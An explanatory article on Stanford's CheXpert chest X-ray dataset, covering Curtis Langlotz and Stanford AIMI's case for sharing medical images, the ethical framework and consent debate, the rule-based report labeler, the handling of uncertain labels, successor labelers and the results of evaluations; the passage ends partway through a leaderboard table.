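# CheXpert and the open medical datasets of Curtis Langlotz and Stanford AIMI

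## Why Langlotz and Stanford AIMI argue for sharing medical images

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Stanford researchers released it in 2019 so that others could train and test AI models on it. One of its authors, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, directs the Stanford Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI), which offers CheXpert and other patient datasets free for noncommercial research. By November 2026, Stanford AIMI said it had released more than 32 datasets.

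Langlotz took his first AI course as a Stanford undergraduate in the early 1980s and later earned a medical degree and an AI-related PhD there. Thomas (2024) wrote in *Clinical translation of machine learning for medical imaging* that Langlotz was still reading chest X-rays two shifts a week. He is also a past president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (July 2026).

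AIMI opened in 2018 with money from Stanford's departments of radiology, pathology and medicine, according to *Developing a Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Langlotz, Kim and colleagues, 2024). In a November 2025 Stanford University interview, *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made in medical AI*, Langlotz credited a co-founder, Matthew Lungren, with the idea of releasing data under a noncommercial licence. He recalled that the approvals took "a couple of years" and that CheXpert came out first. CheXpert was released less than two years after AIMI opened, so either work on the approvals began earlier or his recollection is imprecise.

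### How an image model learns, and why images are scarce

A hospital files each X-ray examination as a study, which may contain several images and is accompanied by a radiology report. In the report, the radiologist describes the images (the "findings") and summarises them (the "impression"). To train a model, researchers pair each study with labels, which are machine-readable statements that a condition such as a collapsed lung is present, absent or uncertain. For CheXpert, a program extracted these labels from the reports. The model takes in an image and outputs a score for the condition. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the model can score images from outside the training set. Mistakes in the labels and gaps in the range of patients both carry over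 into its scores.

Researchers then test the model on new studies against a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. For CheXpert, that is the majority vote of several radiologists. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model scores three radiographs with a collapsed lung at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it at 0.5 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so a hospital still has to choose the score at which the software raises an alarm, and it can't work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

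All this takes a great many images, and hospitals have reasons not to share theirs. US privacy law (HIPAA) treats names, dates, record numbers and similar details as protected health information. Removing or replacing those details is called de-identification, and Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues point out in *Global healthcare fairness* (2022) that HIPAA does not restrict the sharing of de-identified data. But de-identifying images properly is laborious. Langlotz told an RSNA audience in 2020 that patients may wear jewellery bearing their names and that staff sometimes write on images in wax pencil, so people should ideally check every image after the software has processed it, the RSNA Daily Bulletin reported. Labels add to the expense, as an expertly annotated dataset can cost up to millions of dollars to acquire or create, according to Stanford HAI's *The Open-Source Movement Comes to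 Medical Datasets* (2021).

Data sharing also faces obstacles inside institutions. In his talk slides *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing*, Langlotz (2022) listed the presence of several privacy offices or none, fear of having to announce a breach, and legal wrangling over consent and commercial use. For the first, he recommended "persistence" and an enlightened ethics board.

### Langlotz's case from 2016 to 2026

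Before AIMI existed, Langlotz proposed a larger project in *Cloud-Based Petabyte-Scale Medical Image Database for Imaging Research*: an open, searchable repository of medical images from many institutions. He called it a "Medical ImageNet", after the photograph collection that had become the standard for training computer vision models. In 2016, Stanford alone held about 4.5 million studies, comprising 1.15 billion images and half a petabyte (500,000 gigabytes) of data. Digital radiography made up 52% of those studies but only 0.28% of the images. Dividing images by studies gives an average of 1.4 images per X-ray study and about 800 per CT study, so radiographs would be the natural starting point for anyone who wanted many patients and few files.

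Langlotz was then lead author of a 2019 report setting out a research agenda from a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, which RSNA's *Radiology Publishes Roadmap for AI in Medical Imaging* summarises. Two of the report's five priorities describe the kind of work that went into CheXpert: automated labelling, including the extraction of information from reports, and validated methods for de-identifying and sharing images. The report also called for ways to train a model across several hospitals with less need to exchange data. If those methods worked, they would weaken the case for open release, because researchers could learn from images that never left the hospital.

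At the 2020 RSNA meeting, Langlotz called the shortage of public data "a very key shortcoming". To show the effect of training on narrow data, he described an algorithm for outlining the heart on MRI scans that was trained on images from one manufacturer's machines. It did very well on that manufacturer's scans and considerably worse on another's.

His best-known evidence concerns geography. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) describe a study they had published in JAMA. They searched the medical literature from 2015 to 2019 for papers on diagnostic algorithms trained on US patients. They found 74 and could trace the location of at least one patient group in 56 of them. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with five, and 34 states did not appear. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic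 Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) adds that 71% of the traceable studies used patients from at least one of the three leading states and that about 60% used patients only from those states.

The tally counts papers, so a study of a few hundred patients counts as much as one of a hundred thousand. Langlotz somewhat overstated the finding when he told the RSNA audience that more than two-thirds of the data came from three states. Those states account for 51 of the 75 state appearances in the tally, or 68%, but this does not measure their share of the images. The study also did not identify any patients harmed by an algorithm that worked poorly away from where it was trained. Altman himself concluded that researchers still needed to learn how much the imbalance matters. The heart-scan example makes it reasonable to worry, but it involved differences between scanners, not between states.

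Using this study to defend AIMI's own releases is also awkward. Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets* asks users to print a credit line naming Stanford's hospitals and affiliated clinics as the source of the data, so each new release from that source adds to California's lead. Langlotz more or less granted the point in 2020, when he told Stanford HAI that Stanford had led the way in free diagnostic datasets, "but it's expensive and it's not enough", and that other centres needed money to contribute. He has since become a principal investigator of the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which pools images from many sites and so comes closer to the 2016 plan.

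Langlotz has recently put more weight on the volume of data. In the November 2025 interview he said that the training data behind systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were 100 times larger than those behind medical AI. At a 2026 seminar, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*, he blamed the gap on privacy and on the difficulty of combining data from different institutions. Labels now matter less to the argument, because a self-supervised model learns patterns from images and their accompanying text without anyone annotating them. The main limit becomes the supply of images. Stanford was preparing to train such a model on about 1.8 petabytes of imaging data, and Langlotz hoped to release a version for noncommercial research within 12 to 18 months. Outsiders could build on that model, but without the images they could not retrain it from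 scratch or look for faults in its training data.

### The ethical framework of 2020

Scarcity gives researchers a motive for wanting patients' images, which is some way short of a right to them. Langlotz and four Stanford colleagues (David Larson, the bioethicist David Magnus, Lungren and Nigam Shah) tried to supply the rest in an ethical framework that the journal *Radiology* published in March 2020. Laid out as premises, their argument runs roughly as follows:

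1. Once a hospital has used clinical data to care for a patient, the data have served the primary purpose for which the hospital acquired them.
2. From that point everyone should treat the data as "a form of public good", for the benefit of future patients.
3. Everyone with access to the data is a steward, who owes patients protection of their privacy and owes the public wide availability of the data.
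4. Under stated conditions, researchers do not need each patient's consent.
5. A provider that sells access for more than its costs acts unethically, especially if the deal is exclusive.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Radiologists routinely compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, as Langlotz explained to Thomas, so an old radiograph may remain useful in that patient's care for years. Larson, the lead author, allowed for this when he told Borfitz (2020), for *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, that the primary purpose might end at once or in 20 years. He added that drawing insights from pooled, de-identified data is a separate activity. That is a fair answer, but it makes the first premise largely unnecessary, because if research takes nothing away from care, it hardly matters whether care has finished.

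The argument then depends on a duty taken from a 2013 article by the ethicist Ruth Faden and others, who argued that everyone in a health care system, including patients, has an obligation to help improve it. In Larson's version, people have benefited for centuries from what medicine learned from earlier patients and should not withhold the same benefit from later ones. Readers who accept that duty will find the second premise natural, but the argument gives no independent reason to accept the premise to those who think contributing to research is generous and therefore optional.

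The phrase "public good" has since appeared elsewhere, including in Lungren's blunter statement that "medical data is a public good", which Stanford HAI published in 2021. Langlotz supported the idea in the framework he co-authored and in his 2022 talk, where he quoted the framework's central sentence on a slide.

The authors hold that nobody owns the data in the traditional sense when it is put to secondary uses, rejecting the usual answers that it belongs to the patient or to the hospital. They rely on duties instead of ownership. According to Ridley's *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI*, a hospital and an outside organisation sharing data would both safeguard privacy and keep to an agreement on the purposes of use. The recipient would also take on the same duties as the hospital, make no attempt to re-identify anyone, and pass nothing on without the hospital's permission.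 Larson gave an example in RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020). If a patient's name is legible on a necklace in a CT scan, the recipient must notify the hospital and discard the data as directed.

These duties explain why the authors wrote of "wide" rather than "public" release. If people can download a file anonymously, the hospital can't hold them to a promise. Under wide release, users identify themselves, accept the hospital's terms in a data use agreement, and answer the hospital's messages for as long as they keep a copy.

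The fourth premise is the most contentious. The authors would waive consent where obtaining it is prohibitively costly or burdensome, and Ridley gives four conditions: the hospital safeguards privacy, researchers use the data in aggregate, an institution oversees the use, and patients can learn how others may use their data when they consent to care, on a public website or by some other convenient means. RSNA stated that patients would not necessarily be able to opt out, which many of them might not expect.

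### Privacy, consent and money in dispute

Megan Doerr, a genetic counsellor at the open-science organisation Sage Bionetworks, favoured wide sharing but had considerable criticism of the framework when Borfitz interviewed her. Her first complaint was about candour. She said that "de-identified" means less as people can cross-reference more data, and that "We can't promise anybody that their privacy is going to be protected". Larson conceded much of this later in 2020, saying in RSNA's *Protecting Patient Privacy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that "Deidentification is not 100% reliable", though he held that privacy remained paramount and that the field had to keep developing protections.

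Seastedt and colleagues describe an experiment in which another group trained neural networks on a public chest X-ray collection to detect whether two radiographs showed the same patient. The networks could do so even when the images were taken years apart and new disease had developed. To name the patient, an attacker would also need a second dataset that links one of the images to an identity. Seastedt and colleagues reviewed 65 research papers and found few reports of anyone re-identifying people from open health data. Among 186 US news stories on re-identification from 2016 to 2021, 23 discussed actual cases, none of which involved health data. They concluded that slower medical progress would be a greater harm than the privacy risk, especially for poorer countries.

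That is some reassurance, but people who re-identify a patient have no reason to announce it, so a search of published reports will miss those who keep quiet. No release could guarantee privacy, and the framework's demand that hospitals safeguard it seems to have been meant as a matter of degree. Ridley reports that the reliability of de-identification was meant to correspond to the trustworthiness of the recipient.

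Doerr asked who would check that users are trustworthy. Universities have traditionally answered for their own researchers, so there was always an institution to fine. She wondered, half joking, whether Lloyd's of London could answer for a larger and more varied group of users. Larson would make the releasing institution responsible for choosing trustworthy partners and have regulators write penalties for misuse. Doerr knew from the All of Us Research Program, a large federal health study cited as a model in the framework, that vetting took a 25-person team and an expected two to three years to develop. In an accompanying editorial, Elizabeth Krupinski of Emory University welcomed the framework and expected most parties to accept it, but wrote that the hard part would be the minority "who disagree or simply ignore the ethical considerations".

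Krupinski's sentence groups people who ignore the rules, who are a problem for enforcement, with people who disagree, who may include patients. There is evidence that many patients would disagree. Seastedt and colleagues, who favour sharing, cite a survey in which most patients wanted to know how others would use their health information. Most were comfortable sharing it with their own institution but uncomfortable sharing it with companies, and a significant number preferred to consent study by study. These preferences do not settle what is right, but they are hard to reconcile with a framework that depends on trust yet does not promise patients a way to opt out.

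Defenders of waived consent have two replies. Yvonne Lui, a radiologist at NYU Langone Health who spoke at the same RSNA session as Larson, described a "fallacy of consent". She said that reading every agreement one meets in a year would take 76 days around the clock, so people click "agree" unread. That is an argument against burying consent in small print, but a much weaker one against giving patients a single, plainly worded chance to refuse. The better reply is that refusals skew the data. Doerr agreed with the framework on this point, warning that an opt-out would make the data "even more biased" than they already are. How much more would depend on how many patients refused and which ones, and neither she nor Lui offered an estimate.

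Instead of individual consent, Doerr wanted notification, a public debate ending in something like society-wide consent, and laws to compensate people harmed by misuse. The framework's fourth condition already provides some notification, but posting a notice on a hospital website is a weak form of it because patients have to go looking for the notice.

Her remaining worry was the high cost of hosting petabytes of images and harmonising records from different hospitals so that they mean the same thing. If users have to pay, able scientists without funds drop out. Sage had once run a mammography contest without releasing the images. Competitors sent in their models, and Sage ran them on the data and returned the results. This protected the patients, but staff spent exhausting hours harmonising the datasets by hand. Larson answered that whoever benefits should pay, which might mean public funders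 or companies that profit from the resulting tools, and that this doesn't require selling data.

*Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* reports Krupinski's observation that almost every healthcare institution has had a request from a third party to buy its data. The framework would rule out such sales, yet it would let companies profit from algorithms and let hospitals accept industry money for research. Paying for research can be hard to distinguish from paying for data, and Langlotz and Larson, who helped write the framework, have a financial interest in where the line is drawn. In 2024 Langlotz disclosed grants or gifts to his institution from Google Cloud, GE Healthcare and Microsoft, among others, and stock or options in the health AI companies Bunkerhill Health and whiterabbit.ai. Larson also disclosed shares in Bunkerhill.

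AIMI has begun to license data commercially. Langlotz and colleagues had described the planned fees as a way to "help defray the costs" of the open data programme. This is consistent with the fifth premise as long as the fees stay below those costs.

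## How CheXpert turns reports into labels and trains on the uncertain ones

Shared radiographs are of limited use to developers without labels stating what each one shows. Stanford's radiologists had already described the images in their reports, and CheXpert's program, the labeler, extracted the labels from those reports. This spared radiologists from rereading more than 200,000 images, but the labels lack whatever the reports leave out.

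For *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres between October 2002 and July 2017. A radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports to see what a program could feasibly extract, and the team chose 14 "observations" that were common and clinically relevant. Twelve are abnormalities. The other two are "support devices", such as pacemakers and catheters, and "no finding", for studies without any abnormality. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, but the team kept it to represent images that suggested an infection.

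Most experiments focus on five of the 14 labels: atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

### The labeler's three stages

The labeler first searches the report's impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation.

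In the second and most difficult stage, the labeler parses each sentence to establish which words depend on which, so that the "no" in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" applies to both conditions. It then applies rules in a fixed order. The order matters for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", in which a radiologist warns that there may be air around the lung. One negation rule treats "exclude" followed by a condition as a denial, so if the negation rules ran first, they would label the warning negative. The labeler therefore starts with uncertainty rules, including one for "cannot exclude", and a mention that matches any of them skips the negation rules. Mentions that match neither set go through a second set of uncertainty rules, and the labeler treats those that still don't match as positive.

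Because of that default, a denial in unanticipated wording becomes a positive label. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that the labeler marked a fracture as present in a report containing the words "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture".

In the last stage, the labeler gives an observation a 1 if the impression contains at least one positive mention of it. If there are no positive mentions, an uncertain mention gives a "u", for uncertain. If all the mentions are negative, the label is 0, and if there are none, it stays blank. In one sample report, pneumonia got a "u" because the radiologist described a pattern that "can be seen with an atypical infection". Consolidation got a 0 because the radiologist reported none, and fracture got a 1 because of old broken ribs.

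To test the labeler, two radiologists annotated 1,000 reports from patients whose studies had played no part in its development. Irvin and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program marks 100 reports as uncertain, 80 of them correctly, and misses 40 other uncertain reports, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73.

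The team ran the labeler from an earlier US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chest X-ray collection on the same reports. Stanford's labeler scored higher on every comparison, and the gap was generally widest on uncertain mentions. It scored 0.936 against the NIH labeler's 0.661 for uncertain mentions of atelectasis, and 0.762 against 0.167 for uncertain mentions of pneumothorax. Some of the gap is probably because Stanford's team developed its rules on Stanford reports, while the NIH labeler was developed without them. Stanford's labeler still did poorly on uncertain mentions of lung opacity, scoring only 0.286.

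### Five ways to train on a "u"

Uncertainty labels are too common to dismiss. Consolidation is labeled uncertain in 12.78% of the training studies and positive in only 6.78%, and for pneumonia the figures are 8.34% and 2.44%. A model that outputs the probability of a condition needs a numerical target, which the uncertainty label "u" does not provide.

For each condition, the training program measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the condition a probability p, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so confident mistakes cost the most. The simplest treatment of "u" is to mask it:

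L(X, y) = −Σₒ 1{yₒ ≠ u} [yₒ log p(Yₒ = 1 | X) + (1 − yₒ) log p(Yₒ = 0 | X)]

Here X is the image, y is its set of labels, and the sum runs over the 14 observations. The factor 1{yₒ ≠ u} equals 0 for an uncertain label and 1 otherwise, so uncertain labels drop out. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a condition labelled "u". Irvin and colleagues compared five approaches:

- U-Ignore uses the masked loss. The "u" costs nothing and the model learns nothing from it.
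- U-Zeros changes every "u" to 0. The loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, which pushes the model strongly towards a lower probability.
- U-Ones changes every "u" to 1. The loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, which pushes the probability up.
- U-SelfTrained first trains a model with U-Ignore and then replaces each "u" with that model's own prediction. If the prediction is 0.6, the loss is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.20, or 0.70. The loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.6, so the model moves down slightly.
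- U-MultiClass makes "uncertain" a third possible answer. A model that gives 0.2 to absent, 0.3 to present and 0.5 to uncertain has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. At test time the program drops the uncertain share and rescales the rest, so the output is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.6.

They trained the same type of neural network with each approach and tested it on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The AUCs were as follows:

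| Approach | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| U-Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

For each of five conditions, the team tested whether the best approach beat the worst. The difference was significant for atelectasis, where U-Ones beat U-Zeros (0.858 against 0.811), and for cardiomegaly, where U-MultiClass beat U-Ignore (0.854 against 0.828), but not for the other three. The two significant results deserve some caution. Although the team corrected for testing five conditions, comparing the highest and lowest of five scores is more likely to produce a small p-value than comparing a pair chosen in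 advance.

The CheXpert paper bases its explanation on how radiologists write. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" probably means that it is the most likely finding, so counting it as positive is about right. Consolidation often appears in the phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", which earns both conditions a "u". When radiologists examined such images for the reference standard, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation absent. That would explain why U-Ones was the best approach for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. The paper also says that U-Zeros did best on consolidation, but three other approaches scored slightly higher in its own table. Many uncertain cases of cardiomegaly are borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a model that ignores them isn't trained on the hardest images.

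This explanation is plausible, although the CheXpert team offered it after seeing the results. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) partly tested it in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, which compared U-Zeros with U-Ones on CheXpert's separate test set of 500 studies. U-Ones again scored higher on atelectasis, 0.75 to 0.70, though the confidence intervals touched. On enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest that includes the heart, U-Ones scored 0.30, worse than guessing, while U-Zeros scored 0.69. The training data contain more uncertain than positive labels for this condition, so U-Ones more than doubles the positive examples. Many of the added ones may come from noncommittal remarks about an unchanged heart.

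A developer should therefore choose how to handle uncertain labels separately for each condition, as Irvin and colleagues did for their final model. However, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) sets all of CheXpert's uncertain labels to negative, including those for atelectasis, and describes this as standard practice.

The choice of how to treat uncertain labels may matter less where radiologists hedge less. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) used GPT-4o to label X-ray reports of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. Its elbow models reached an average AUC of 0.80 whether uncertain labels were set to true or to false. However, according to the published version, GPT-4o found only some of the uncertain cases that people identified, so fewer labels differed between the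 two approaches.

### Most negatives are silence

A 0 in the training data seldom means that a radiologist explicitly ruled out the finding. The 2019 paper's table lists atelectasis as "negative" in 68.7% of studies, but it evidently combines explicit negatives with reports that don't mention atelectasis. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), which describes the later release that includes the reports, counts the two groups separately. Atelectasis is explicitly negative for 0.6% of images and not mentioned for 69.4%. These figures count images rather than studies, but Smit and colleagues found nearly the same split in 190,460 reports (0.53% and 68.15%).

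The pattern is less extreme for other conditions, but it holds for all of them. In the same 190,460 reports, radiologists explicitly ruled out pneumothorax more consistently than any other condition, but 72% of the reports with neither a positive nor an uncertain label for pneumothorax did not mention it.

Treating an unmentioned finding as absent is often reasonable, since a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung is unlikely to leave it out of the report. It is much less reliable for findings that are already known or not relevant to the reason for the X-ray. Patients in intensive care have frequent X-rays, and radiologists don't always mention an enlarged heart that hasn't changed. As a result, some X-rays that show an enlarged heart are labeled 0 in the training data.

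### Why reports and images disagree

Chambon and colleagues compared the labeler's output with two sets of radiologists' labels. Its average F1 over the 14 observations was 0.92 against labels from radiologists who had read the reports, but 0.35 against labels from radiologists who had looked at the images. (Their description appears to swap the two test sets. According to Irvin and colleagues, two radiologists annotated 1,000 reports and eight annotated the images of 500 studies.) Chambon and colleagues, who included Langlotz, warned that labels generated from reports "might not be reliable for training image pathology classifiers". Stanford had released CheXpert five years earlier for training such classifiers.

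The figure of 0.35 is somewhat harsh. It comes from only 154 studies and gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) used all 500 studies, included only the eight observations with at least 50 positive cases, and took the better of U-Zeros and U-Ones for each. With these choices, the labeler averaged 0.54.

They also asked a radiologist to label the 500 impressions without seeing the images. The radiologist's labels had an average F1 between 0.47 and 0.56 against the image readings, depending on how uncertain cases were scored. The labeler did about as well as the radiologist from the same text, so most of its disagreement with the image readings must come from differences between the reports and the images, which better software for reading reports could not fix.

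Another radiologist reviewed the disagreements and found several causes. Some came from the labelling instructions. People reading reports marked only the most specific condition, so they left the broader "enlarged cardiomediastinum" blank when a report described cardiomegaly, while people reading images marked both. As a result, enlarged cardiomediastinum was positive on the image and negative in the report in 223 studies. In other cases, the impression omitted something the radiologist had described under "findings". Access to earlier images also mattered. A radiologist who had seen an earlier radiograph might report a "decreased" effusion, while someone who saw only the current image found too little fluid to count. There were 65 effusions that were positive in the report and negative on the image.

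In that last group, it is not clear that the image reading is correct. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label the images and reports of 650 studies from Cambridge separately, using CheXpert's categories. Of the findings positive on the images, 59% were negative in the reports, and 40% of the findings positive in the reports were negative on the images. The radiologists agreed well with each other on the reports but poorly on some of the images. For atelectasis, their agreement on images was 0.15 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior radiologist then settled the disagreements, but a reference standard that starts from so little agreement can't be assumed to show what the patient actually had.

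Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute more of the label errors to the labeler. Two radiologists reviewed 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each of six labels, and each agreed with about half of the labels. For 70 images, at least one radiologist disputed the label, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist's reading. If this sample is typical, the labeler often mislabels reports.

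This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. One of the six labels was "lung cancer", which is not among CheXpert's 14 observations, but leaving it out raises agreement only to 52%. The pneumothorax result is harder to explain. One radiologist accepted 20% of the labels and the other 40%, yet in the 2019 test the labeler scored 1.000 at finding mentions of pneumothorax and 0.977 at recognising denials. If those 1,000 reports resembled the rest of the dataset, about 90 would have been positive, and 0.977 corresponds to about a dozen errors, too few to make most of the positive labels wrong. The sample was small, as the paper acknowledges, and the way the images were selected or matched to labels may explain part of the result.

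Models still learned from imperfect labels. Irvin and colleagues compared both the labeler's output and their trained model with readings of the test set images. On four of the five main conditions, the labels did no better than the model trained on them, even when the team counted every "u" as correct. Errors that vary from one report to the next probably cancel out over many thousands of examples, but consistent omissions, such as intensive care reports that don't mention the heart, would not.

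### CheXbert and the language models

Smit and colleagues built CheXbert, the successor to the rule-based labeler, from a version of the language model BERT already trained on biomedical text. They first trained it to imitate the old labeler on CheXpert's reports, then refined it on 1,000 reports annotated by radiologists. To get more training text from those 1,000 reports, they used software to translate each one into German and back. This produced useful paraphrases, such as "broken ribs" for "rib fractures", but occasionally also nonexistent words, such as "costophrine".

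On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital, CheXbert reached an F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for the rule-based labeller. A radiologist scored against a colleague's annotations reached 0.805, so there was little room left for improvement. CheXbert could handle wording that the rules could not, such as a heart "slightly larger but still within normal range", which it correctly labelled negative for cardiomegaly. It labelled the CheXpert reports in 18 minutes on a graphics processor, while the old program took 36 hours on an ordinary processor.

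In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality*, Jain and colleagues found that CheXbert's labels agreed with the image readings no better than those of the older CheXpert labeler. Both labelers had a weighted F1 of 0.55, and image models trained on either set of labels reached a weighted AUC of 0.83.

The team did better with VisualCheXbert, which is meant to predict from a report what a radiologist would see in the image. Having radiologists read the images for hundreds of thousands of studies would have cost too much, so the team used an image model instead. They trained it on CheXpert, used it to score the MIMIC-CXR radiographs, and trained BERT to predict those scores from the reports. The weighted F1 against image readings rose to 0.73, and the AUC of image models trained on the new labels rose to 0.87. However, the team fitted the last step, which converts BERT's scores into labels,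 on CheXpert's test set, holding out one study at a time. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the habits of the radiologists who read those 500 studies.

Newer language models label reports about as well as CheXbert. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, adapted a small language model and tested it on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. It averaged 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the rule-based labeler. The same programs scored lower in Smit and colleagues' study, so only comparisons within each study are very informative. In *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, six language models averaged 0.96 over five conditions on CheXpert reports, while a fine-tuned BERT averaged 0.94.

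Language models can also label conditions outside the original 14. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven models and chose Gemini 3 Flash, which extracted findings more inclusively than the others, to relabel the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR reports. It had no expert labels to check against, so it measured only how well the models agreed with one another, and it noted that shared errors could go unnoticed. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) did include expert review. It used GPT-5.4 to recheck the labels of a chest CT dataset, and radiologists who reviewed 97 of the model's general disagreements with the existing labels sided with the model in 72.

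*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) proposes replacing the single "u" with a probability based on how strongly the radiologist hedged. It also uses expert rules for 14 diagnoses to add findings that usually accompany a diagnosis but that the radiologist didn't mention. The researchers demonstrated the method on a different set of chest X-ray reports and suggested also using it on CheXpert. A finding added this way would still be inferred from text, so someone would have to look at the radiograph to confirm it.

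## How models are tested on CheXpert, and what later studies found

For the CheXpert test set, Irvin and colleagues had eight board-certified radiologists read the images, because testing a model against labels extracted from reports would reward it for copying the labeler's mistakes. Each radiologist read 500 studies, one from each of 500 patients outside the training data, and marked every condition as present, likely, unlikely or absent. The team counted "present" and "likely" as positive and the other two as negative. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard and compared the model's performance with that of the other three.

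Three of the five radiologists whose votes set the reference standard had also labelled the 200 studies the team used to choose its final model. This favoured models that agreed with those three, which may have helped the chosen model slightly in the comparison. The reference standard is also more reliable for some conditions than for others. According to RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations*, the eight radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on pneumothorax and support devices, but their agreement was low on pneumonia and consolidation.

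### The model against three radiologists

A radiologist's yes-or-no answers give one sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and one specificity (the share of unaffected patients correctly cleared). A model outputs scores, so each threshold for a positive result gives a different pair of values, and the pairs form a curve. If a radiologist's point lies below the curve, then at some threshold the model would have found more cases with no more false alarms. This comparison favors the model, because a hospital has to set its threshold before it knows which patients have the condition.

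The final model's AUC was 0.97 for pleural effusion, 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.9 for cardiomegaly, edema and consolidation. It beat all three radiologists individually on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, but not their majority vote. It beat two of the three on consolidation and did worse than all three on atelectasis.

When a condition is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. If 30 of the 500 patients had consolidation, a model that found 24 of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would raise 47 false alarms. Only about a third of the patients it flagged would have the condition. Irvin and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of precision against recall, which reflects this problem, and their model scored only 0.44 on consolidation.

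The team acknowledged two limits to its comparison of the model with radiologists. Neither had the patient's history or earlier images, and radiologists read X-rays less accurately without them. The team also did not test whether the differences in performance were statistically significant.

Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, supplied some of the missing statistics, using eight models that other groups had trained on CheXpert. They compared yes-or-no answers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the reference standard:

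MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect positive answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect negative answers. A reader who finds 16 of the 20 patients with a condition and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 without it scores 0.66.

On the CheXpert test set, the eight models and the radiologists performed about equally overall. The models were significantly better on cardiomegaly (0.643 against 0.566) and significantly worse on pleural effusion (0.621 against 0.671). The original model had beaten every radiologist on effusion. The later models ranked effusions almost as well as the original, with an average AUC of 0.960, so the reversal probably comes from using a single threshold.

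### The competition, 2019 to 2022

Stanford opened a public competition on the five conditions in January 2019. Teams uploaded their code to CodaLab, an online research platform, which ran it on test images the teams never received (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *CheXpedition*). This prevented teams from training on the test set and let the organisers run the same programs on other images later. By November 2019 the organisers had received 94 models.

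Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* ranks the entries by mean AUC over the five conditions. It also gives the average number of comparison radiologists, out of three, whom each entry beat. These are some of the entries:

| Rank | Entry | Date | Mean AUC | Radiologists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAUC-v1 | 31 August 2020 | 0.930 | 2.8 |
| 2 | Hierarchical-Learning-V1 | 1 September 2019 | 0.930 | 2.6 |
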